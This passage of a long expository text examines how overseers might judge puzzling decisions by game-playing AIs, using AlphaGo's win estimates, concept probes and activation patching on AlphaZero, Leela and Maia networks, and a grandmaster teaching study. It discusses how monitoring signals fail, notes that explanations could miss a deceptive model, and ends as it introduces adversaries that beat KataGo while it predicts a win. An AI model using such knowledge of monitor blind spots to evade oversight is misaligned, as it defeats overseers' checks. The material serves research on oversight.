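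Many people took this for another blunder. Redmond compared AlphaGo's apparent mistake to the one in game 4, although he placed it at move 48. In a tweet reproduced in Fortune (2016), Hassabis celebrated AlphaGo's comeback from "the initial big mistake". He also said that it had stumbled against a tesuji, a clever, unexpected move according to BuzzFeed News' *Why It's A Good Thing That A Machine Just Beat A Human*. At the press conference, he more carefully attributed the judgement to the commentators, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

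Fan examined the program's data and found that the win rate "had barely changed at all". He concluded that AlphaGo was not confused the way it had been in game 4. He wrote that move 58 was a foolish choice for a human player looking for the best move, but that White was not behind across the whole board.

He also found some compensation for the lost stones. AlphaGo's next move, 60, was a large move that Black could have refuted before the exchange of 58 for 59. After the exchange, the same refutation would have let White bring the dead stones back to life. By move 68 White had made a large profit at the bottom of the board, confined Black to the corner and built a strong wall facing outward.

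The published estimates rose from there:

| After move | AlphaGo's win estimate | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | White has protected a corner |
| 68 | above 70% | White has gained territory and a strong wall |
| 80 | 76% | Lee has retreated instead of extending into the centre |
| 90 | 84% | Lee has failed to reduce White's central area |
| 106 | 86% | White has secured another corner |
| 144 | 92% | The endgame is near |

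Lee resigned at move 280. His own mistakes account for some of the rise. Fan believed that Lee would normally have extended into the centre at move 79, and that his unexpected gain from the dead white group may have made him too cautious. AlphaGo's analysis also favoured the extension, which would have left the result uncertain.

People who assessed the board without AlphaGo's figures also thought White was doing well. Robert Jasiek, who writes on judging Go positions, counted the territory after the sacrifice and gave White at least a small lead. John Fairbairn, in a discussion of Jasiek's analysis, believed that most professionals would prefer White after move 68. These judgements support Fan's view that AlphaGo was not behind. They don't show that letting the group die was right, because neither includes an estimate of how much better White's position would have been if the group had escaped.

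### Why a steady estimate does not clear a decision

A program's own move, whether excellent or terrible, normally changes its win estimate little, because the estimate already accounts for the move its search favours. The estimate falls only when the program finds something it had missed, which may take several moves if a blunder comes from a blind spot.

AlphaGo made a serious mistake at move 79 of game 4, when its value network still put its chance of winning near 70%. Someone reading the log a move or two later would probably have seen what Fan saw in game 5, a puzzling move with no sharp drop in the estimate afterward. The confusion that Fan contrasted with game 5 became obvious in the estimate only at move 87. It would have been fairer to compare move 58 of game 5 with move 79 of game 4, when the estimate had not yet collapsed either.

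Some made-up numbers show how little a steady estimate may prove. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that a strange move is a blunder. The estimate stays steady after 90% of sound moves but also after 80% of blunders, because the program seldom recognises its blunders immediately. When the reviewer sees a steady estimate, the probability of a blunder becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47.

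The reviewer has learned almost nothing. If only 10% of blunders left the estimate steady, a steady estimate would reduce the probability of a blunder to 10%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how often the program overlooks its own mistakes in that kind of position.

In game 5, the most recent evidence about the reliability of AlphaGo's win estimate was bad. Two days earlier, the estimate had failed in a complicated fight in which an unexpected tactical move mattered. The apparent mistake in game 5 came in the same kind of fight, and Redmond thought the two apparent mistakes were similar. Good calibration over thousands of quieter positions would not have removed the doubt about the estimate in such fights.

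A win estimate can also stay steady when an agent misses an opportunity, because the estimate won't drop if the agent never saw the opportunity. AlphaGo's estimate stayed steady at move 58. If the continuation the commentators wanted would have won the game outright, and AlphaGo had recognized this, the estimate should have been close to 100% before the move and fallen sharply after it. So either the continuation was weaker than the commentators believed, or AlphaGo had failed to see its strength. Fan allowed for the second possibility when he wrote that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to wrap up the game.

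Later evidence supports Fan's conclusion more strongly. Eight moves after the mistake in game 4, the estimate had collapsed. Ten moves after move 58 in game 5, it had risen above 70%, and human judges who did not rely on it agreed that White was in a good position. This makes it unlikely that move 58 was a losing mistake that AlphaGo failed to detect. But a reviewer gets this evidence only after it is too late to stop the move, and it doesn't show whether another move would have been much better.

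A reviewer could have investigated that question by making AlphaGo search the commentators' continuation as thoroughly as its own choice. A rise in the continuation's value with more simulations would have indicated that AlphaGo had missed a win. If the value had stayed near that of move 58, the reviewer would have had some reason to doubt the commentators, although a second program with different weaknesses would still have been a useful check.

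### Chance of winning and margin of victory

A program can also give up points without any fall in its estimate if the estimate ignores the margin of victory. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network to predict only the winner, so a win by half a point counted the same as a win by 50. hyu2000 explains in *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo* that a standard program of this type may take any winning path, because the margin does not affect its choice. Human players usually look for the move that gains the most points, so they may see a mistake when the program gives some away.

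The win estimate is the probability that the program's final margin is greater than zero, so it depends on both the expected margin and the uncertainty around it. Suppose a program expects to win by 12 points, with a standard deviation of 8. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the chance of winning is about 93%. The program then gives up 5 points to settle a dangerous fight, leaving an expected margin of 7 points and a standard deviation of 4. Its chance of winning rises to 96%, so the move is good by the program's own objective even though it looks like a mistake when judged by the score.

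This effect is strongest when a program is well ahead, and AlphaGo was not well ahead at move 58. The British Go Association reports that Redmond thought AlphaGo's mistake in game 5 had lost it only about 5 points. If the win estimate is 60% and the final margin has a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected lead is about 2.5 points. Losing 5 points with nothing in return would leave the program expecting to lose by 2.5 and reduce its chance of winning to about 40%, a drop that an accurate estimate would have shown clearly. Indifference to the margin therefore cannot by itself explain why AlphaGo's estimate hardly changed. Either White received real compensation, as Fan's account of move 60 suggests, or the estimate left out something that White could have gained.

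The distinction explains the later part of game 5 better. Redmond found the game close throughout, and Lee resigned when he was about 2.5 points behind. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had already reached 92% at move 144, where Fan noted that White's lead was small but that AlphaGo's endgame analysis was trustworthy. A lead of 2.5 points gives a 92% chance of winning if the standard deviation is about 1.8 points, so the commentators could reasonably call the game close in points even though AlphaGo was very likely to win by its own estimate.

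A program that ignores the margin also plays strange moves when it is behind. Losing by 1 point is no worse for it than losing by 30, so it may try a move that works only if the opponent makes a mistake and otherwise loses points. Late in game 4, AlphaGo played several odd moves that seemed to test Lee, and they lost points when he answered accurately. An overseer who chose which decisions to investigate by how bizarre they looked might have started with these. But AlphaGo played them after its win estimate had fallen, and investigating them would have revealed little about the original failure at move 79.

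Logging the expected score helps with some of these cases. KataGo predicts the score as well as the winner. If its expected lead drops by 5 points while its win estimate holds steady, the score estimate reflects a loss of points that didn't lower the estimated chance of winning. If neither estimate changes, the move may have lost no points, or both estimates may have failed to reflect the loss.

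## Reading human chess concepts in AlphaZero's value estimate

Fan Hui had to work out for himself why AlphaGo's win estimate rose during game 5. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), a team from DeepMind and Google working with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for such reasons inside AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They asked whether ideas that chess players use, such as king safety, appear in the network's internal activity, and whether these ideas can account for its value estimate.

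AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer feeds both the policy prior and the value head. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without tree search, so the value estimates in their study are raw values.

### How a concept probe works

In this study, a concept is any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple one assigns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for material (the worth of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and a total score. The team added 116 concepts of its own.

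A concept probe tries to recover the concept's number from the activations of one layer. If z is the list of activations and c is the concept's true value, the probe for a numerical concept is

g(z) = w · z + b,

which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Training chooses the weights that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · Σ|w|.

The last term penalizes every nonzero weight, which makes the finished probe sparse, meaning that it relies on relatively few activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the weighted sum into a probability. The network itself stays fixed while the probe is trained.

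The numerical probes each learned from 100,000 positions out of recorded human games, and the team tested them on 30,000 others. The measure of fit was

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0.

A high r² proves little by itself, because the input already contains the whole position and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute any of these concepts without help from AlphaZero. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum removes most of that power. To check what remained, the team also trained probes on the raw input, on a network with random weights, and on random targets. The random targets scored zero everywhere, and the raw input and untrained network scored low for many concepts. A much higher score in a trained layer therefore means that AlphaZero's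 computation has put the concept into a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

### Which concepts appeared, and when

The 2021 preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes on the tenth layer of trained networks predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. This means the probes' squared errors were less than a quarter of those from guessing the average score. AlphaZero had never seen a human game or Stockfish's formula.

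Many concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 of the million training steps. Later in training, the scores rose quickly over the network's first ten layers and then levelled off. One exception was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, which became steadily easier to read through every layer. Recognising such a threat requires looking one move ahead, so the network seems to do a little lookahead without any search.

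For other concepts, the probes' accuracy eventually fell. They predicted Stockfish's threats score better and better as AlphaZero improved, and then worse. After about 100,000 steps, the material score also became harder to read from the later layers. AlphaZero may have developed a better notion of a threat that no longer matched Stockfish's, or the later layers may have kept only the information needed to choose a move. The falling r² therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaZero stopped taking account of threats or material.

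The list of concepts also leaves out a lot. When the team split the activations into recurring patterns without any list, they couldn't name most of the patterns in the later layers. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) later extracted some unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters.

### Predicting the value estimate from concepts

A probe can recover king safety from a layer even if the value head ignores it. To study the value estimate directly, McGrath and colleagues reversed the procedure and predicted the value head's output from the concepts:

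predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b).

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the value head also ends with it. The team fitted the weights on 100,000 positions and repeated the fit for versions of the network saved at different points in training.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first uses only differences in piece counts, such as how many more knights one side has than the other, to predict AlphaZero's value estimate. By 128,000 training steps, the weights on these differences had settled near the values beginners learn, in which a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine.

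They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled so that their weights were comparable. At the start of training, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space (control of territory) became reliably non-zero first, at 2,000 steps, and material dominated the early predictions. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became reliably non-zero only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from about 32,000.

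The sixth concept, imbalance, adjusts the material count for particular combinations of pieces. Its weight rose slightly, then soon fell back to about zero. Probes could read imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one, so AlphaZero computed something related to it but doesn't seem to have used it directly in the value estimate.

As a separate check, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw any of these results. He found that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. In his view, the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety, because the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks. King safety also gained weight in the value predictions during that period.

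The individual weights should be interpreted cautiously because the concepts overlap. A player with more pieces usually has more mobility too, so the fitted model can attribute to one an effect that belongs to the other. A large weight for mobility shows that mobility and the value estimate rise together in these positions, but not that the estimate would rise if only the network's representation of mobility changed.

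### What the largest errors had in common

The most useful result for flagging came from a probe's largest errors. McGrath and colleagues compared Stockfish's total score in every test position with the score predicted by a probe at the tenth layer of the fully trained network. They then looked at the largest 0.05% of the errors, about 15 of 30,000 positions. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

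These positions occur in the middle of an exchange. Black has just captured something, often of great value, and White is about to recapture. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board, so it includes a black queen that White is about to take. This does no harm when Stockfish plays, because it searches to the end of the exchange before using the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and use the network's value there, so that value has to account for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues offered this explanation as a hypothesis, but the pattern is almost certainly not a coincidence. Even if White could take the queen in one position out of ten, the chance of finding this in all 12 of 12 unrelated positions would be one in a trillion.

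The team found the vulnerable queens without looking for them specifically. They sorted 30,000 positions by how badly a known formula matched what they could read from the network, and the dozen worst matches all had this explanation. An overseer could do something similar with a value estimate by predicting it from every concept people have thought of, then examining the positions where the prediction is furthest off.

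The discovery was modest, since any chess player can see that a queen is about to be captured. It exposed a gap in Stockfish's formula but taught nobody anything new about chess. An overseer would have to add the missing concept, refit the model and see which positions came up next, perhaps many times, before finding one that puzzled an expert.

The errors also came from comparing Stockfish's score with a probe's estimate of that score from the tenth layer. An overseer would want to compare the value head's output with what the six concepts predict, but McGrath and colleagues did not examine the positions where that prediction failed.

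### Splitting a value shift into concepts and a remainder

The value model nevertheless suggests how such a flag could work. Because tanh compresses large values, the arithmetic is simpler if the overseer first undoes it. Let u be the number whose tanh is the value estimate. Then, between one turn and the next,

change in u = w₁ × (change in c₁) + w₂ × (change in c₂) + … + remainder.

The remainder is the part of the change that the known concepts don't predict. The table shows this calculation for two turns, using invented weights. In both, the agent starts with a value estimate of 0.10, which is an expected score of 55% if a draw counts as half a win. Each concept is measured from the agent's side, in standard deviations.

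| | Weight | Change when the agent wins a pawn | Contribution | Change when the agent sacrifices a pawn | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.60 | +0.5 | +0.30 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| King safety | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| Mobility | 0.20 | +0.2 | +0.04 | +0.1 | +0.02 |
| Threats | 0.15 | +0.2 | +0.03 | +0.2 | +0.03 |
| Sum of contributions | | | +0.37 | | −0.20 |
| Actual change in u | | | +0.40 | | 0 |
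| Remainder | | | +0.03 | | +0.20 |

When the agent wins a pawn, its value estimate jumps to 0.46, an expected score of 73%. A rule that flags value shifts would send this turn to a reviewer. The split shows that the concepts, mainly material, account for nearly all of the jump, so there is little to investigate.

When the agent sacrifices a pawn, its value estimate stays at 0.10, so a value-shift flag isn't triggered. But the value predicted from the concepts drops to −0.10, or an expected score of 45%. Something not on the list of concepts is keeping the estimate up, and the remainder of 0.20 marks the turn for review. This method could therefore catch a long-planned sacrifice without anyone specifying which move a human would have expected.

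A large remainder doesn't show that the agent has understood something, because the agent may be wrong, as AlphaGo was after move 79 of game 4, or the model may be too simple. For example, an exposed king matters more while the queens are on the board, and a weighted sum of separate concepts can't represent that. An overseer would therefore have to measure how large the remainder usually is. If it exceeds 0.20 on 5% of ordinary moves, a 40-move game will produce about two alarms even when nothing unusual happens.

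### Information that the network has but does not use

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs find correlations, not causes. A network can contain a concept that doesn't influence its decisions, and a recent experiment shows that the difference between the concepts it contains and the ones it uses can be large.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts what a human player of a given rating would do, including mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at a low rating and the best move at a high one. They then trained probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. Probe accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the rating, while the share of best moves rose from 14.4% in the lowest rating band to 89.4% in the highest. A reviewer probing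 whether the network had represented a threat would therefore have got almost the same answer whether or not it was about to respond to that threat.

Jiao and colleagues intervened in the network to test whether the concepts could affect its moves. They used a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks activations into many separate features, to find the features most closely associated with each concept. Amplifying these features raised the share of best moves in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. This difference is evidence that the concepts can affect the moves, which a probe could not have provided.

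Behavioural tests also go beyond probes, though they fall short of an intervention. In Hex, two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite edges of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, built Hex positions that an AlphaZero-style agent could win only by using a particular pattern, such as a pair of stones that the opponent cannot separate. The trained agent passed these tests, which shows that it could use the patterns. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. But Lovering and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether errors in representing a pattern lead to errors in play, so the activity their probes detected may not have produced the winning moves.

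### Changing a network's activity to see what matters

Activation patching tests this link directly. A researcher runs the network on two positions that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, applied this to the way Leela Zero handles ladders. A ladder is a chase across the Go board in which the fleeing stones are captured at the edge unless a friendly stone stands in their path. Over 50 pairs of positions, the network gave the attacker's next move an average probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when a stone blocked it. Du copied activations from the blocked positions into the clear ones and computed

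effect = (log p after patching − log p clear) / (log p blocked − log p clear).

An effect of 0% means the copied activations made no difference, and 100% means they account for the whole change. Each of Leela Zero's layers has 256 channels, which are grids of activations covering the board. Patching a single channel in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to cutting the move's probability from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

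When Du plotted the channels' activations, she also found some that appeared to play out the ladder, but patching showed that they had no causal role in the behaviour. Anyone inspecting the network by eye would probably have chosen these channels as the explanation. Even the channel that did matter was not a ladder detector, because its activity barely changed when Du moved a stone to remove the ladder.

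Patching has produced evidence that a chess network looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. In some positions, the activations on the squares where pieces would land in later moves had an unusually large influence on the network's next move.

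### When the value head and the policy disagree

A chess network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move Leela Chess Zero would have chosen at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these "forgotten" puzzles, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Patching showed that the network was still looking ahead normally.

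Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the solution. Like McGrath and colleagues, they used concepts from Stockfish 8. For each layer, they calculated how much a move drawn from that layer's preferences would be expected to change each concept:

expected change in c = Σ (probability of move m) × (c after m − c before m).

The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats. The team then shifted the activations just before the final layer to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones, which was much better than shifts in random directions did. The experiments used a single network, and Stockfish's formulas only approximate what the network represents. Still, the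 results show that changing something close to a human concept changes the network's moves.

The value head could have exposed most of these errors. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. The estimate for the current position alone would not have helped, because it averaged 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. The value head had also missed the win until it evaluated the position one move later. An overseer who saw only the game log would have seen a player who seemed to be in trouble make a quiet move.

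To catch the error, the overseer would have to run the value head on the position after every legal move and flag the decision when another move scores much higher than the chosen one. In chess this usually takes a few dozen passes through the network. The 97.0% figure comes entirely from positions where the policy was wrong, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the check would raise in ordinary play. The check is also mainly useful for agents that act without search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training-time search on the same puzzles, the most visited move was correct 99.4% of the time.

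## Teaching grandmasters the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves

A list of human concepts cannot explain a move that AlphaZero plays because of an idea people have never had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such ideas without starting from a human list, then tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn them from examples. This is the fullest attempt so far to investigate moves that experts do not understand.

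AlphaZero's value estimates helped determine which of its choices to study. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives many of the details.

### Finding choices that have a reason

Schut and colleagues used two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policy priors favoured different moves. AlphaZero must have learned late in training whatever separates the two versions, so these positions were likely to involve advanced ideas. The data came to 1,308 games and 3,974 positions.

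They ran tree search on each position and took AlphaZero's preferred line (its best move, the best reply, and so on). They compared this with inferior lines from the same search, which they identified by lower value estimates or fewer visits. The 2023 version sets the thresholds at a value gap of 0.20 (10 percentage points of expected score), a 10% gap in visits, or both.

The estimates also helped the researchers avoid looking for reasons that may not exist. AlphaZero might prefer one line to another because it increases something useful, such as the activity of its pieces, or avoids something harmful, such as losing a piece. But the choice might also be arbitrary, if both lines contain the same concepts and end in positions worth about the same. The researchers therefore ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts.

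An overseer could apply the same rule to any puzzling decision, since a reviewer who insists on a reason for a near tie may invent one. However, the rule is only as reliable as the value estimates, and it can discard famous cases. Schut and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge unique to machines, but later programs rate some alternatives about equally, so the rule would exclude comparisons between the move and those alternatives.

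### Solving for a direction in the network's activity

Like a concept probe, the method looks for a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, but it learns the weights from AlphaZero's preference for one line over another rather than from positions that people or programs have labelled.

Let z⁺(t) be the layer's activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) the activations at the same step of an inferior line. The method finds the list of weights v that

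minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t.

The first line makes v sparse. The second requires the weighted sum to be at least as high along the chosen line of play as along the inferior one. For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed. In practice, the chosen line of play has to score higher by some positive margin, because otherwise setting v to all zeros would satisfy every condition.

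Suppose there are two activations, two steps and a required margin of 1. The activations are (3, 1) then (4, 2) along the chosen line, and (2, 1) then (2, 3) along the inferior line. The differences are (1, 0) and (2, −1). The smallest solution is v = (1, 0), which gives margins of 1 and 2. The second activation gets a weight of zero because the first separates the lines on its own.

The real layers have 16,384 activations, so a few dozen inequalities leave a huge number of possible directions, many of which would fit one position by chance. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice by adding inferior lines that branch off after the first, second or a later move of the chosen line. Each branch adds more inequalities that the same v has to satisfy.

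The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They fed 17,184 positions from each source through the network and counted the independent directions needed to describe the activations. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games needed 8,269 directions and human games needed 7,857. In a layer of the part that outputs the policy prior, they needed 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions needed almost the same number, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans, so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the difference.

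Neither layer is in the value head. The value estimates determined which lines were compared, but the resulting concepts describe what distinguishes AlphaZero's plans and do not break its value estimate into parts.

### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

Most of the directions were of no use for teaching. To filter them, Schut and colleagues first looked for other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and called these positions prototypes of the concept. They then chose a student from the earlier versions of AlphaZero, taking the latest one that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This student could therefore play chess but apparently lacked the concept.

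The student learned to match the final version's policy prior on some of the prototypes and was then tested on prototypes it had not seen. If it didn't improve, the concept was rejected. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The team also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that any improvement came from the concept and not just from a stronger teacher. These students improved much less. Students trained on prototypes made 50 passes through a small set and reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. But they also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did, so at least part of what they learned was useful beyond the concept.

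The second filter tested whether a concept was better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each v from the main directions in the activations for human games, and again from those for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score was

error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions.

They kept a concept only if this score was positive regardless of how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 10,000 candidates, 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 would pass both.

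A positive score shows that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of grandmaster games, as represented by AlphaZero's own network. It doesn't prove that no human knows the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may combine familiar ones, and that any description in ordinary words will make it sound familiar.

### A queen retreat instead of an attack

In one of the prototypes, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5) and try to break through. One of the grandmasters in the study chose this move, according to the 2023 version.

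AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 (Qc1), planning to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan reduces the pressure on the black king and is slow, which gives Black time to prepare, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Comparing the values of the two moves could have flagged this decision, because the attack gives up an advantage that the retreat keeps. A flag for sudden changes could easily have missed it, as it can miss any move planned well in advance.

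A reviewer would learn from the comparison that the attack is worse, but not why. With the concept, the reviewer also has other positions in which the same direction in the network separates the chosen line from inferior ones. Schut and colleagues look at these positions together and describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces dynamically across the whole board. They warn that such labels oversimplify, and their method doesn't produce a written description.

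They also tried to relate new concepts to known ones by fitting a graph of the links between them. The graph linked another of AlphaZero's concepts to space and to recapturing pieces. These links are clues for an expert to follow up, but they are far from explaining a particular move.

According to the 2023 version, the team preparing puzzles for the grandmasters rejected positions where the predicted outcome changed abruptly. They also decided against selecting puzzles by the size of the value gap, because the estimates were noisy and the rule would have favoured tactics, short sequences that win something immediately. A flag for value shifts would therefore have picked out some of the positions they rejected, and sorting by value gap would have ranked slow plans lower. A value gap may be better as a minimum requirement, to exclude near ties, than as a measure of how much a decision deserves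 study.

### The experiment with four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Schut and colleagues published the players' scores anonymously. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, and the experiment covered 13 in all.

The players worked at home in three phases:

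1. In the first phase, they had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept, choosing a move and describing their thinking.
2. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. In the third, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues did not tell the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to, or name the concepts. They randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. Their count of 36 to 48 puzzles per player includes the first set twice, so each player saw 24 to 31 different positions.

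All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The journal gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would fit 7 of 16.) Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

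The players' comments were mostly admiring, calling ideas "clever" and "very nice" and one move "something new". They also found the positions hard and, after seeing AlphaZero's solution, called one idea "hard to spot". In a puzzle where AlphaZero played a quiet queen move to d2, a grandmaster explained that the move prevented a black knight's advance and prepared a later pawn sacrifice. The same player called the sacrifice "not natural" because it opened lines near White's own king. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the teaching phase and two of four afterwards.

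### How much the players learned

The improvement is probably more than luck, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in that average) of 0.12, which would make the gain seven times the standard error. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the standard error calculated in the usual way from the variation between concepts is at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 times the standard error. A cruder check counts only whether each score rose or fell. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would have risen about 5% of the time.

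Even a real improvement could have a different cause. The experiment had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The experiment with student networks included this comparison. The grandmasters' gain might therefore come from learning to look for quiet, surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they routinely search for such moves anyway. That may be true in their own preparation, but it is less clear for a set of puzzles in which the natural move has repeatedly turned out to be wrong.

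A chess writer offers another explanation in a Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Players may know an idea well and still reject it because they miss a critical move several turns later. In one puzzle from the post, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, inviting Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3.

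In one line that follows, White gives up the queen, worth nine points in the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White is better if Black's pawn is on h6, but Black is much better if it is still on h7. Every strong player knows about provoking a weakness, but it is hard to see that this one makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later.

This is a plausible account of why the grandmasters missed so many puzzles, including 27 of the 51 in the final phase. It explains their improvement less well, because an hour with AlphaZero's solutions is unlikely to have made a world-class player much better at calculating. The players may have learned which lines were worth calculating, and the experiment is too small to distinguish that from learning a concept.

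The scoring is also a problem because the correct answer was whatever AlphaZero played. According to the 2023 version, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a failure, which guards against lucky guesses. But the team had not selected the puzzles for a large value gap, so some "wrong" answers may have been nearly as good as AlphaZero's move. Recording how much value each player's move gave up would have been more informative. A player whose average loss fell from 0.30 to 0.05 would have learned something even without matching AlphaZero. Checking the answers with a different engine would also have helped, because a player who learns to agree with AlphaZero will copy its mistakes too.

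### Attempts to build on the method

In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nie, Badrinath and colleagues still found few studies that used superhuman chess programs to teach people. Their system uses records of 1.5 billion attempts on Chess.com to recommend existing puzzles to players. They use past data to estimate how much it would help beginners, so the work doesn't test whether experts can learn a machine's new ideas.

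Other researchers extended the search for concepts in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024). They also compared the best line with inferior ones, but used a sparse autoencoder to extract many features at once instead of solving a separate problem for each concept.

Teaching might work better as a conversation. Schut and colleagues suggested letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would show them why their plan fails. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further, with a language model that works out what a player already understands and chooses puzzles and explanations to match. The proposal depends on a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues concede that such conversations could miss important behaviour in a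 deceptive one. They think directly inspecting the network may be more suitable for high-stakes safety work.

Queen, a model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, has some of the necessary parts. It connects a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, then writes out a move and the reasons for it. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen is rated 2,697, and the chess network inside it is rated 2,987. Without that network, the language model is rated 514, and it lost all 32 of its games. Queen's good moves therefore depend on the chess network, but its rating doesn't measure whether the written reasons match what made the network prefer those moves. Grandmasters could test the explanations by reading them for one set of positions and then predicting the network's moves in another.

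## Go programs that lose while predicting a win

AlphaGo's win estimate stayed high for about eight moves after its mistake in game 4 against Lee Sedol. Researchers have since trained opponents that cause the same kind of failure in KataGo, a program that plays far better than the best humans, and beat it in nearly every game. For most of a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, so a person reading the log would think it was winning easily.

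### Training an opponent against a frozen program

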